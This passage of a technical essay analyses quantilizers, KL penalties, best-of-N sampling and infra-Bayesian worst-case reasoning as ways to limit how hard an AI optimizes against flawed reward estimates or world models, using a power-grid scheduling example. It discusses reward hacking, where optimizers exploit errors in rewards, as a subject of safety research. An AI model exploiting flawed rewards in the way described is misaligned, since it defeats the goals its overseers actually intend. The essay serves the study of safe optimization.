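where KL(S‖D) is the average, under S, of log(S(a)/D(a)). This is the relative entropy that Hansen and Sargent apply to models, now applied to plans. The solution multiplies each plan's base probability by exp(U(a)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, so a larger β keeps the planner closer to the base distribution. Developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a reward model learned from people's judgements.

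The penalty controls the average of the log ratio, whereas quantilization caps the ratio for every plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. If the faulty plans had high enough estimated utility, a rule limited only to the same KL divergence could raise their total probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 57 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the quantilizer.

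Bounding the estimates removes this loophole. If every estimate lies between 0 and B, no plan's probability rises by a factor of more than exp(B/β), and Taylor's argument still holds with that factor in place of 1/q. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) similarly uses a bounded reward model to limit a language model's KL divergence from its base policy.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail badly without such a bound. They write the estimate as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies have an arbitrarily high estimate and almost no KL divergence from the base policy, yet are no more useful than it. These policies choose a vastly overrated action just often enough to raise the average estimate. If the error and true utility are independent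 and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens.

A similar result holds if the planner picks at random among plans whose estimates exceed a threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, raising the threshold without limit brings the average true utility back to that of the base distribution. The selected plans have higher and higher estimates, but mostly because of error. Taylor's bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits harm and doesn't guarantee any improvement.

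Kwa and colleagues also looked at real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model, which suggests light-tailed errors. The researchers warn that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors, and that errors are probably not independent of true utility in practice.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler. The planner draws N plans from the base distribution and runs the one with the highest estimate. It can only run a plan that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given plan at least once is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap on each plan's probability as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and Taylor's bound applies with a factor of 100. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the chance of running a faulty plan is again at most 1 per cent. Best-of-N has a slightly lower average estimated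 utility. With normally distributed estimates, the best of 100 plans averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

This cap weakens as N grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that when a reward model is accurate only on average over the base policy's answers, best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical size. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Their alternative uses a penalty that grows faster than KL when an answer's probability rises far above its base probability. Its performance does not degrade as N increases, so it is safe to increase N without knowing the critical size.

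A planner loses the guarantee altogether if it adds a bonus for familiarity to each plan's score and then runs the plan with the highest total. As *when to use quantilization* points out, this rule tends to select a single plan. If that plan has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the rule multiplies its probability by 10,000, and that plan may carry all the hidden harm. KL regularization avoids this because it penalizes the whole distribution over plans, so the planner still randomizes.

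### When the base distribution gives poor protection

Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random is very likely safe, even if they can't vouch for any particular apple. The comparison fails if many of the apples are rotten. If 1 in 50 of the operators' schedules leaves the grid vulnerable to a cascading failure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose such a schedule every time and still satisfy Taylor's bound.

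Spreading a distribution evenly over outcomes does not make it trustworthy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules that tend to seek power. A uniform distribution gives every possible outcome equal weight, regardless of what people would do. By contrast, MIRI hopes that seizing resources and handing the decision to a maximizer would both count as bizarre under a distribution based on human behaviour.

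The protection also depends on where the plans come from. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* asks whether a superintelligent planner could generate thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan until they filled the top fraction. The reply is that the planner only ranks plans, and the samples come from a separate model of what trusted people would do. That answers the objection as long as the two are separate, but a planner that proposes its own candidates lacks this protection.

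Even when errors are rare overall, they may be common among the plans that look good. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state and then stays in one picked at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that at least a share 1 − δ of the states pass any threshold δ. If a share f of all states is corrupt, at most a share f/(1 − δ) of those that pass are corrupt, and the rest have a true reward of at least δ. With f = 0.001, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward per step. Ordinary reward maximizers can lose nearly all of the maximum reward under the same conditions.

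The result requires the policies that the agent samples from to get their rewards from different states. Everitt and colleagues explain why with the example of a single corrupt state that an agent can enter and leave in many ways. Many different policies then earn high observed rewards, but they all earn them in that state, so sampling among them gives no protection. On the grid, a thousand high-scoring schedules that run different power stations may all overload the same misrated line.

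Taylor's bound also assumes that hidden effects are costs. Suppose that 1 per cent of ordinary schedules turn out £50 million worse than estimated and another 1 per cent turn out £50 million better. The operators' estimates are then right on average. But if the bad surprises rank in the top tenth and the good ones don't, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses £5 million on average. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions and only their average is limited, no rule except imitation has any guarantee. According to *When to use quantilization*, this is the right model for a fully general autonomous task, since even ordinary actions can have large and complex consequences.

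Finally, useful plans may be too rare in the trusted distribution. The cap applies to good plans as well as faulty ones. If the operators would come up with an excellent schedule once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 runs it at most once in ten billion choices. It never runs a schedule they would not come up with.

Huang and colleagues show that this limit applies beyond quantilizers. To measure how well the base policy covers a better policy, they divide the better policy's probability of each answer by the base policy's, then average this ratio over the better policy's answers. If the better policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives once in 10,000 times, this coefficient is 10,000. Suppose the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then every method of choosing answers, however much computation it uses, falls at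 least 0.25 short of the better policy in some case where the coefficient is at most 10,000. The reward model can be very accurate on average and still be unreliable on answers that the base policy hardly ever gives.

Relaxing the limit does not solve the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that if neither the reference policy nor the reward function is good enough, a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps performance low, while a weak one lets the new policy exploit errors in the reward.

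### Is the loss of performance too high?

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss quantilizers under "limited optimization", as a defence against AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards. They think limiting the amount of optimization would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. They expect this to reduce performance significantly, so they do not expect the method to be worth the loss.

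Shah and colleagues treat robust training criteria as a separate option. For example, training an agent for minimax regret discourages it from relying too heavily on one view of the world and may help it in situations not met in training. They say the purest forms of this approach would also greatly reduce performance, but they think researchers may be able to make that loss considerably smaller while keeping the safety benefits. They also say that nobody had tested most of the methods in this group on frontier AI systems.

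Their judgement on quantilizers is thus an expectation, and it concerns flawed rewards. If an AI overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, they count that as a mistake, and mistakes are outside the paper's scope. To address mistakes, they recommend more capable AI, checks on individual actions, gradual deployment and avoiding situations with extreme stakes.

The loss depends on q and on the base distribution. In the normal example above, the highest of a million estimates averages about £14.9 million, while a quantilizer with q = 0.05 averages £12.1 million. If the operators improved until their average schedule saved £12 million, with the same spread, the same quantilizer would average £14.1 million. A developer can therefore recover performance by improving the base distribution, without loosening the limit. This is feasible for tasks that people or trusted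 systems already do well. For tasks at which an AI is meant to far surpass every trusted source of plans, Shah and colleagues are probably right about the loss.

The comparison also has to use true performance. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to travel and stay upright. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the score, so limiting optimization helped. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two.

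A developer still has to choose q. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that the kind of flawed objective that leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe can improve on current practice when given to a sufficiently constrained agent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. This argument supports having a limit but doesn't establish how tight it should be.

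Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide what level of risk to accept. Trial and error is a poor way to choose q because some failures appear only under strong optimization, so results may keep improving as a developer lowers q and then suddenly collapse. Taylor's bound lets the developer set q in advance, but only with a credible upper limit on how much harm the base distribution already does.

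## When soft selection is itself worst-case reasoning

A quantilizer's guaranteed average is its average estimate minus k/q. This is the lowest its true average can be if the estimates are too high by k on average under the base distribution. The guarantee is a worst case over a set of possible truths, which is also how maximin scores a plan. Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy showed that a quantilizer is the maximin choice for a planner that knows only how large its average error is. Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, later proved a general theorem that includes their result as one case.

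### Scoring a distribution by its worst utility function

A credal set holds the utility function fixed and lets the probabilities of the outcomes vary. Appel does the reverse. The planner chooses a distribution S over plans, and what varies is the function V that gives each plan's true utility. An infrafunction is a convex set of such functions, and it scores S by

min { E_S[V] : V in the set }.

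In the earlier example, two schedules are worth 10 each, and the worst case can lower their values by 4 in total. If the planner runs one with probability s and the other with probability 1 − s, the whole loss falls on the likelier schedule in the worst case, so the score is 10 minus 4 times the larger of s and 1 − s. The score rises linearly from 6 at s = 0 to 8 at s = 1/2, then falls linearly back to 6 at s = 1.

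With a single utility function, the plot would be a straight line, and no mixture could beat the better of the two plans. The minimum of several straight lines is concave, meaning it never curves upwards, so its peak can lie in the middle. Appel also proved the converse, that every concave score for distributions, subject to a mild continuity condition, is the worst case over some closed convex set of utility functions. The set is unique if it also includes every function that is at least as high as one of its members for all plans. Adding those functions never changes the worst case.

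The proof in *Infrafunctions Proofs* is geometric. For any point above a concave surface, some plane passes below the point without dipping below the surface. Each such plane gives the expected values of one utility function, and together the planes trace out the surface from above. KL regularization maximizes a concave score, so it must be maximin over some set of utility functions. The theorem doesn't identify the set or give a reason to believe that the true utility function is in it.

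### From average error to a quantilizer

Suppose a planner has estimates U and a base distribution D, and believes only that

E_D[|U − V|] ≤ ε.

In words, the estimates are off by at most ε on average over the plans people already use. The absolute value prevents an underestimate of one plan from cancelling an overestimate of another.

If the planner chooses the distribution S, the error lowers its expected result by

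E_S[U − V] = Σ D(a) × (S(a)/D(a)) × (U(a) − V(a)).

Let M be the largest value of S(a)/D(a) for any plan. Replacing every ratio with M and every error with its absolute value can only increase the sum, so the loss is at most M × E_D[|U − V|], which is at most Mε. The loss can also be this large. If the only error is that the plan with the largest ratio is worth ε/D(a) less than its estimate, the average error is exactly ε and the loss is exactly Mε. The worst case is therefore

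guaranteed value of S = E_S[U] − εM.

A planner that commits to one rare plan has a very large M. If D never produces that plan, M is infinite and the planner has no guarantee.

If M is fixed at 1/q, no plan a can have a probability above D(a)/q, and the q-quantilizer has the highest average estimate of any S within that cap. A quantilizer is therefore an optimal choice whatever the best value of M is, so the planner only has to find the best q.

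For example, suppose the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under D, and ε is 0.005. The top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q:

| q | Average estimate | Largest loss from error | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2ε), which is 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 gives the same guarantee as imitation. If D consisted of 10,000 equally likely plans, a planner that always ran the best one would have an M of 10,000 and could lose 50.

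In this example the best guarantee, 0.90, is also the estimate of the lowest-ranked plan that the quantilizer keeps. To see why no rule can guarantee more, suppose the true utility equals the estimate up to 0.9, and every plan with a higher estimate is really worth 0.9. The error then affects only the top tenth of plans and averages 0.05 among them, or 0.005 overall, so the planner can't rule this case out. No plan in it is worth more than 0.9. In general, the best cut-off b is also the best guaranteed value. It is the point at which the average excess of the estimates over b, counting plans below b as zero, equals ε.

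The same calculation works for the operators' four kinds of schedule. The heavy-import schedule, with a base probability of 0.02, falls £34 million short of its estimate, so the average error is £0.68 million. A planner that knew the average error, but not which schedule was responsible, would set the cut-off at £8.75 million and q at 0.4. It would run the heavy-import schedule 5 per cent of the time, the lean one 12.5 per cent and the standard one 82.5 per cent. Its average estimate would be £10.45 million and its largest possible loss £1.7 million, which guarantees an average of at least £8.75 million. The true average would be exactly £8.75 million, compared with £7.7 million for imitation and £5 million for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

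We can also start from q and find the ε for which it is the best choice. With evenly spread estimates, q = 0.01 is best if ε is 0.00005. A developer who sets q = 0.01 because it sounds cautious is therefore acting as if the average error were a hundredth of its value in the example above.

### Larger penalties for larger errors

The average error treats one error of 100 like a hundred errors of 1. Appel's ball theorem covers measures that give large errors more weight:

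(E_D[|U − V|^p])^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where p is at least 1. The functions V that satisfy this form an "Lp ball" of radius ε around U. The worst case for a distribution S is

E_S[U] − ε × (E_D[(S/D)^p′])^(1/p′),

where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The formula comes from Hölder's inequality, a general form of the step that replaced every ratio with the largest one. The best S gives each plan a probability proportional to D(a) × max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p − 1) for some cut-off b.

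| p | What ε limits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average error | A quantilizer: all plans above the cut-off keep their relative base probabilities |
| 2 | Root-mean-square error | A linear tilt: a plan twice as far above the cut-off has its base probability multiplied by twice as much |
| ∞ | Largest error of any plan in D | Ordinary maximization over the plans in D |

As p rises, the condition limits large errors on rare plans more tightly, so the planner can select harder. If the root-mean-square error in the evenly spread example is at most 0.005, the best cut-off and the guaranteed value both rise from 0.90 to about 0.958. With p = ∞, the worst case subtracts the same ε from the value of every distribution over plans in D, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

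*Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the best distribution only at what it calls a "physics level of rigor", by requiring that no small shift of probability between plans improves the score. Capping the estimates gives a complete proof for finite p. Let b be the value for which the excess of U over b has size exactly ε under the chosen measure. The capped function min(U, b) then lies in the ball, so no distribution can guarantee more than b. For the distribution in the theorem, Hölder's inequality holds with equality, and the guaranteed value is exactly b.

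The case p = 2 matters in practice because developers often train reward models by minimizing squared error. The worst case is then E_S[U] − ε√C, where C = E_D[(S/D)²] is the coverage coefficient that Huang and colleagues use to measure how well a base policy covers a better one. Their alternative to best-of-N sampling penalizes the chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1, and they describe it as an application of pessimism under uncertainty. The method is therefore both a limit on selection and a form of worst-case reasoning.

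The factor ε√C also appears in limits on what any method can achieve. Huang and colleagues' lower bound for choosing answers with an imperfect reward model is ε√C/4. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related limit for algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset. For each such algorithm, there is a true reward compatible with the error budget under which it loses on the order of ε√C, with a probability that stays above zero. Unlike another part of the loss, this part does not shrink as the data grow. A planner that knows only its average squared error cannot remove it with a better search method.

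### KL penalties as worst cases

Appel wrote that it was unclear what uncertainty about utility would lead an agent to use a softmax, the rule that KL regularization produces. The set behind it consists of all V for which

E_D[exp((U − V)/β)] ≤ 1.

If the estimates are exactly right, the left side equals 1. Any overestimate raises it, so underestimates elsewhere have to bring it back down. Because of the exponential, large overestimates raise it disproportionately.

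The derivation takes one line of algebra and one inequality. Subtract KL(S‖D) from the average of (U − V)/β under S:

E_S[(U − V)/β] − KL(S‖D) = E_S[log(exp((U − V)/β) × D/S)].

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The right side is therefore at most log E_D[exp((U − V)/β)], which is at most zero for every V in the set. Rearranging gives

E_S[V] ≥ E_S[U] − β KL(S‖D).

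The two sides are equal when U(a) − V(a) = β log(S(a)/D(a)), and this error satisfies the condition because the average of S/D under D is 1. The KL-regularized score therefore equals the lowest expected utility over the set.

With evenly spread estimates and β = 0.1, the softmax has an average estimate of 0.90 and a guaranteed value of 0.77. In the worst case, every plan is worth 0.77, so the planner has overestimated its highest-rated plan by 0.23 and underestimated its lowest-rated plan by 0.77. The planner therefore has no reason to prefer one plan to another. Game theorists call this indifference, and it is typical of contests in which neither side can improve its strategy.

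Reinforcement-learning researchers reached these results by asking why agents trained with such penalties cope well with changes. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a robot to push an object to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. With ordinary training, the robot had learned a single route, and the object almost always hit the obstacle. With a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the actions are, it had learned many routes, and the object often got around the obstacle. Eysenbach and Levine proved that the score with this bonus equals the lowest expected reward over a particular set of reward functions.

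*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the result to any concave objective that depends on how often an agent takes each action in each situation. It also shows that the resulting policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the KL set above, its worst-case error and similar sets for a wider family of penalties. In one example, an agent in a simulated grid earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst case lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises it for moving towards the water. The agent's randomness protects it against this change.

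They also corrected an odd implication of the earlier analysis, that the agents are not robust to the reward they trained on. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution differ only by a constant, so they produce the same policy, but the constant changes the guaranteed value. With the KL penalty, the original reward belongs to the set, and a stronger penalty gives more robustness, as one would expect.

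The KL set limits errors on rare plans much more tightly than the average-error set does. In the KL set, the overestimate for a plan with base probability d is at most β log(1/d). If β is 0.1 and the plan's base probability is one in a million, that limit is 1.38, whereas a limit of 0.005 on the average error allows an overestimate of 5,000. This explains the failure that Kwa and colleagues proved for heavy-tailed errors. With such errors, E_D[exp((U − V)/β)] is infinite for every β, so the true utility lies outside the KL set and the KL guarantee doesn't apply. The average-error guarantee still holds if the average error is finite and the planner knows an upper limit on it.

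### From utility errors to world-model errors

So far the uncertainty has been about the utility of each plan. A world model instead predicts the probabilities of outcomes, and the planner uses them to estimate each plan's utility. Suppose the utility of an outcome lies between 0 and B, and let the model's error on a plan be the largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of any event (the total variation distance). The plan's estimated utility is then off by at most B times that error. If the model's error averages at most τ under the base distribution, the estimates are off by at most Bτ on average.

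Suppose savings range from zero to £20 million, and the model's error averages 0.001 over the operators' usual schedules. The estimates are then off by at most £20,000 on average. If the estimates follow the same normal curve as before, the best q is again about 0.05.

When each plan either succeeds or fails, the translation is exact. Suppose the model predicts chances of success that are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent under D, with an average error of at most half a percentage point. A planner that considers the set of all world models within this limit, and applies maximin to distributions over plans, will choose at random from the top tenth, with a guaranteed success rate of 90 per cent. This requires no separate rule against selecting too hard, because the set of world models already allows large errors on any rare group of plans. When outcomes are more varied, the quantilizer's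 guarantee still holds, but another distribution may have a better one, because some errors in the estimates may not correspond to any possible error in the model.

Eysenbach and Levine prove a related result for errors in an agent's model of how actions change the world. An imagined adversary can alter the probabilities of what happens next, making large changes in a few situations or small ones in many, as long as the average change stays within a budget. An agent trained with an entropy bonus and a suitably pessimistic reward maximizes a lower bound on its worst-case score. The budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so more random behaviour comes with protection against a larger set of models. However, the pessimistic reward may be hard to calculate because it generally depends on how random the real environment is.

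These results all rely on a coupled set, in which an error on one plan uses up part of a shared budget. If each plan instead has its own error limit r(a), the worst case is E_S[U − r]. This is an ordinary average, so the planner can always do best by running a single plan, the one with the highest U(a) − r(a). A familiar schedule with an estimate of £10 million and a limit of £0.3 million scores £9.7 million, and beats an unusual one with an estimate of £14 million and a limit of £6 million, which scores £8 million. Separate limits therefore make the planner more cautious about unfamiliar plans but give it no reason to randomize.

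Suppose the planner in the earlier example with evenly spread estimates knows both that their average error is at most 0.005 and that no plan's estimate is off by more than r. If r is below 0.1, running the plan with the highest estimate guarantees 1 − r, which is more than the quantilizer's 0.90, and no other rule guarantees more. If r is above 0.1, the limit r doesn't help, and the quantilizer is still the best choice.

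In this example, a good enough set of models makes soft selection unnecessary. The limit can be fairly loose, since 0.1 is twenty times the average error, but it has to hold for every plan the planner might pick, including plans nobody has tried.

### What the equivalence depends on

Deriving soft selection from maximin still requires a trusted base distribution. The set of models is defined using this distribution, D, on which the planner believes its estimates are accurate. If the set instead contains only two models of electricity demand, nothing keeps maximin close to the operators' habits, and it will recommend an unprecedented schedule if both models predict a good result.

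The belief about ε needs support too. One critic of the infrafunction approach asked how anyone could establish such a limit without running plans from the base distribution, including the most dangerous ones. The grid operators have already run many of these schedules, so their records provide some evidence. A developer who uses a much broader base distribution to give the AI more freedom has no such records.

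As with the rigged coin, randomizing helps only if the opponent must place the error before seeing which plan the planner draws. If the opponent saw the draw first, each plan would score U(a) − ε/D(a).

Mathematical equivalence is also easy to obtain. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that entropy-regularized learning can solve any worst-case reward problem if the agent receives the right substitute reward. That substitute is the logarithm of the probabilities in the worst-case solution, so someone has to solve the original problem first. Appel's theorem about concave scores is similarly general and would give even a foolish rule a worst-case description. The case for quantilizers is stronger because the set in their worst-case description expresses a partly testable belief that the estimates are accurate on average for ordinary plans.

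Appel wanted the equivalence because an agent with a single utility function would gain by removing its own randomness, while an agent with an infrafunction might not. For a single choice, a quantilizer and a planner that relies on a separate error limit for each plan differ in practice when a limit is wrong. A quantilizer tuned for an average error of 0.005 guarantees 0.90, but its true average can fall to 0.75 if the average error is really 0.02. The planner lacks this protection, because it may run a plan every time if the plan's estimate is high and its limit is far too low.

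## Errors that the set of models leaves out

A lower expectation is a guarantee only if the credal set contains the true environment, which may be the case for some plans and not for others. Suppose every model in a grid planner's set tracks demand, generation and the limits of the power lines, but none includes voltage. Gas plants help hold the voltage steady, and the operators' usual schedules always run several of them, so the omission does no harm under those schedules. A schedule that shuts most of them down is an uncovered plan, meaning one for which the true environment lies outside the set.

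Such plans tend to look very good. This schedule saves money by no longer paying for something that none of the models accounts for. It is cheap and safe under every model in the set, so its lower expectation is high.

### How maximin finds false guarantees

If the set covers every plan, each plan is worth at least its lower expectation, including the plan chosen because its lower expectation is highest. Selecting hard therefore does no damage, and searching through more plans can only raise the guarantee. A planner that relies on ordinary estimates lacks this protection, because its expected disappointment can grow with the number of plans it compares.

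A few uncovered plans are enough to make a maximin planner fail. Suppose there are 100,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. The set covers 99,900 of them, and their lower expectations range evenly from £5 million to £10 million. The other 100 are uncovered, and each has a lower expectation of £12 million but actually loses £20 million. A maximin planner is certain to run one of these, although they make up only one plan in a thousand, because their lower expectation is the highest. It would still lose £20 million if 99 of the 100 were removed, since it would run the one that remained.

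This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to lower bounds instead of estimates. Each lower bound includes a safety margin, but a large search can select an option whose estimate is too high by more than that margin. Suppose 100,000 schedules are each worth £10 million, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £1 million. The planner subtracts £3.09 million from each estimate, so each lower bound has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. About 100 of the bounds are still too high, and the highest is on average £11.29 million, which is £1.29 million more than any schedule is worth.

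A statistician can fix this by widening the margin to £5.6 million, so that the chance of any of the 100,000 bounds being too high is about 0.1 per cent. But that calculation uses the known distribution of the errors, and the planner has no such distribution for the effects of a variable that its models omit.

Leaving out the true distribution is less serious when the set contains one close to it. If the truth differs from a distribution in the set by at most δ in total variation, a plan's lower expectation is too high by at most δ times the range of possible utilities. In the heatwave example, the chance of the higher peak ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 across the credal set. If the true chance is 0.5, the lean schedule is worth −£5 million on average, £3 million less than its lower expectation of −£2 million. That difference equals a δ of 0.1 times the £30 million between the schedule's best and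 worst results.

Grading the models also limits the damage when the trusted models narrowly miss the truth. With a graded set, the score is a minimum over all distributions, including the true one, so a plan's true value is at least its score minus the penalty on the truth. With θ at £30 million and a trusted probability of 0.2, the lean schedule scores £1.14 million. If the true probability is 0.5, the penalty is £6.69 million, so the schedule is worth at least −£5.55 million.

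A model's closeness to the truth helps much less once the planner updates on evidence. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved that Bayesian models can be arbitrarily close to the distribution that generates the data and still make the largest possible prediction error after conditioning on observations. For example, suppose a certain combination of heat and wind occurs on one day in 10,000, and a model predicts that a schedule always works in this weather, but it always fails. Averaged over all days, the model is off by only 0.0001. Once the planner observes that weather and updates, the model is completely wrong. A credal set made up of such models is wrong in the same way.

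### The dispute over missing hypotheses

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa address missing hypotheses by arguing that an agent can hope to learn some true property of its environment even if none of its hypotheses describes the whole environment.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. In the simplest version, residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. Each route has one intersection, where it crosses a third road. A hypothesis fixes only two averages, the number of trips on the third road and the total number of trips to the beach and cinema. The split between beach and cinema can depend in any way on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Although the algorithm does not know the two averages at first, its total shortfall from the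 best guaranteed result grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so the average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero.

The total is useful even without the split. If the red and green lights each last 30 seconds at both intersections, a driver from the neighbourhood waits 7.5 seconds on average, whichever way they go. Over 10,000 trips, that adds up to about 21 hours.

Leaving aside the traffic on the third road, suppose the algorithm considers 20 seconds of red and 40 of green for these drivers. The average wait falls to 3.3 seconds, and the guaranteed total for 10,000 trips falls to about 9 hours. But if the shorter wait tempts people to make 30,000 trips, they will wait about 28 hours in total. The hypothesis allowed for every split but assumed that the number of trips stays the same under every timing, so the new timing is an uncovered plan with a false guarantee.

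One critic of infra-Bayesianism argued that if hypotheses are missing, the agent does not have the worst case either, so the problem is simpler but has not gone away. A newer introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, makes a related argument against Bayesian agents, citing "no-free-lunch" theorems from learning theory under which no agent can even treat every environment as possible in its prior. An infra-Bayesian agent can include a hypothesis that allows every environment, but this hypothesis gives it no regularity to exploit.

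If the true environment satisfies one of an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn which one, then in the long run the agent gets at least the value that this hypothesis guarantees. The theory gives no guarantee if the environment satisfies none of the hypotheses. This condition is central because performance guarantees in general environments are the main motivation for developing the theory, according to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an outside evaluation.

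Still, the condition is much easier to meet than the Bayesian one. A precise model is false if it gets any probability wrong, whereas a hypothesis about two averages only has to be right about those averages. The modeller can also make the hypothesis more modest without knowing why the total might change, as long as they know which timings to doubt. For example, the hypothesis could fix the total at 10,000 for familiar timings and allow anything up to 30,000 for unfamiliar ones. The new timing would then have a guaranteed wait of 28 hours, compared with 21 for the old one, so the algorithm would keep the old one.

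The infra-Bayesian answer can cover unknown causes only if the modeller knows which plans they might affect. In the voltage example, the modeller lacks this knowledge if they consider a schedule familiar because its demand and generation look ordinary, and do not notice that it runs too few gas plants. Later evidence might show that the hypothesis is false, but only if the planner survives the mistake.

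Adding a small probability that "anything could happen" does not correct for errors that the set of models leaves out. Like the national blackout that threatened every schedule, this would lower the scores of all 100,000 plans by the same amount, so the plans with those errors would stay at the top.

### Quantilizing the guaranteed values

A planner can use both methods. It ranks plans by lower expectation, then samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution instead of running the highest-ranked plan. The protection this gives is a direct consequence of Taylor's bound for quantilizers. Let η be the share of the base distribution that is uncovered, and let the cost be 1 for an uncovered plan and 0 for a covered one. The average cost under the base distribution is η, so

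chance of running an uncovered plan ≤ η/q.

With η = 0.001 and q = 0.05, the chance is at most 2 per cent.

The same argument limits the loss of value. Let H be the largest amount by which any plan's lower expectation exceeds its true value. Covered plans have no overstatement, and uncovered plans have at most H, so

average true value ≥ average lower expectation − (η/q) × H,

where both averages are over the planner's choices. In the example with 100,000 plans, H is £32 million, the gap between a guarantee of £12 million and a loss of £20 million. In millions of pounds:

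| q | Largest chance of an uncovered plan | Average lower expectation | Largest shortfall | Corrected guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 7.50 | 0.03 | 7.47 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.77 | 0.32 | 9.45 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 9.92 | 0.64 | 9.28 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10.18 | 3.20 | 6.98 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 12.00 | 32.00 | −20.00 |

All the uncovered plans rank at the top here, so these limits are exact. With q = 0.05, the planner samples from 5,000 plans, 100 of which are uncovered. With q = 0.001, it samples only from the uncovered plans and does as badly as maximin.

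The combined rule can protect the planner when each method alone would fail. Suppose another 5 per cent of plans overload a power line on hot days, and a single model with the wrong line limit ranks them near the top. A quantilizer using this model with q = 0.05 may choose a faulty plan every time, because 5.1 per cent of the base distribution is now faulty, enough to fill the top 5 per cent. If the modeller adds a second model with the correct limit, the lower expectations of the overloading plans fall. Only the original 0.1 per cent of plans remain uncovered, so the chance of running one of them is again at most 2 per cent. Maximin over the two models would avoid overloading the line but would still run an uncovered plan.

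The set of models removes errors that someone has thought of, so the quantilizer can select harder among the remaining plans. But lower expectations can undervalue good plans. If a faulty model in the set predicts disaster for a good plan, the combined rule may never choose it.

### Where the combined rule gives little protection

The bound is useless when η is close to q. If 2 per cent of the base distribution is uncovered, a planner with q = 0.05 could run an uncovered plan 40 per cent of the time, and if 5 per cent is uncovered, it could do so every time. A developer who broadens the base distribution to include more inventive plans will probably raise η, because the models have been tested less on those plans.

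As with any quantilizer, a small chance of error can still be unacceptable if a single mistake is ruinous. A 2 per cent chance of a £10 billion blackout allows an expected loss of £200 million per choice. To keep the expected loss below £1 million with q = 0.05, fewer than one plan in 200,000 could be uncovered. Even raising q to 1, which amounts to imitation, would allow an expected loss of £10 million with η = 0.001. Physical safeguards may help more than a change in the selection rule. If automatic switches isolated the affected region and limited the damage to £50 million, the expected loss at a 2 per cent chance would be at most £1 million per choice.

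The formula also treats every uncovered plan as the worst one. If the average overstatement under the base distribution is known, the planner can use that average divided by q instead. Suppose only 1 in 100 uncovered plans could cause the £10 billion blackout, and the rest are each overstated by £32 million. The largest expected shortfall is then about £2.6 million, compared with £200 million under the formula.

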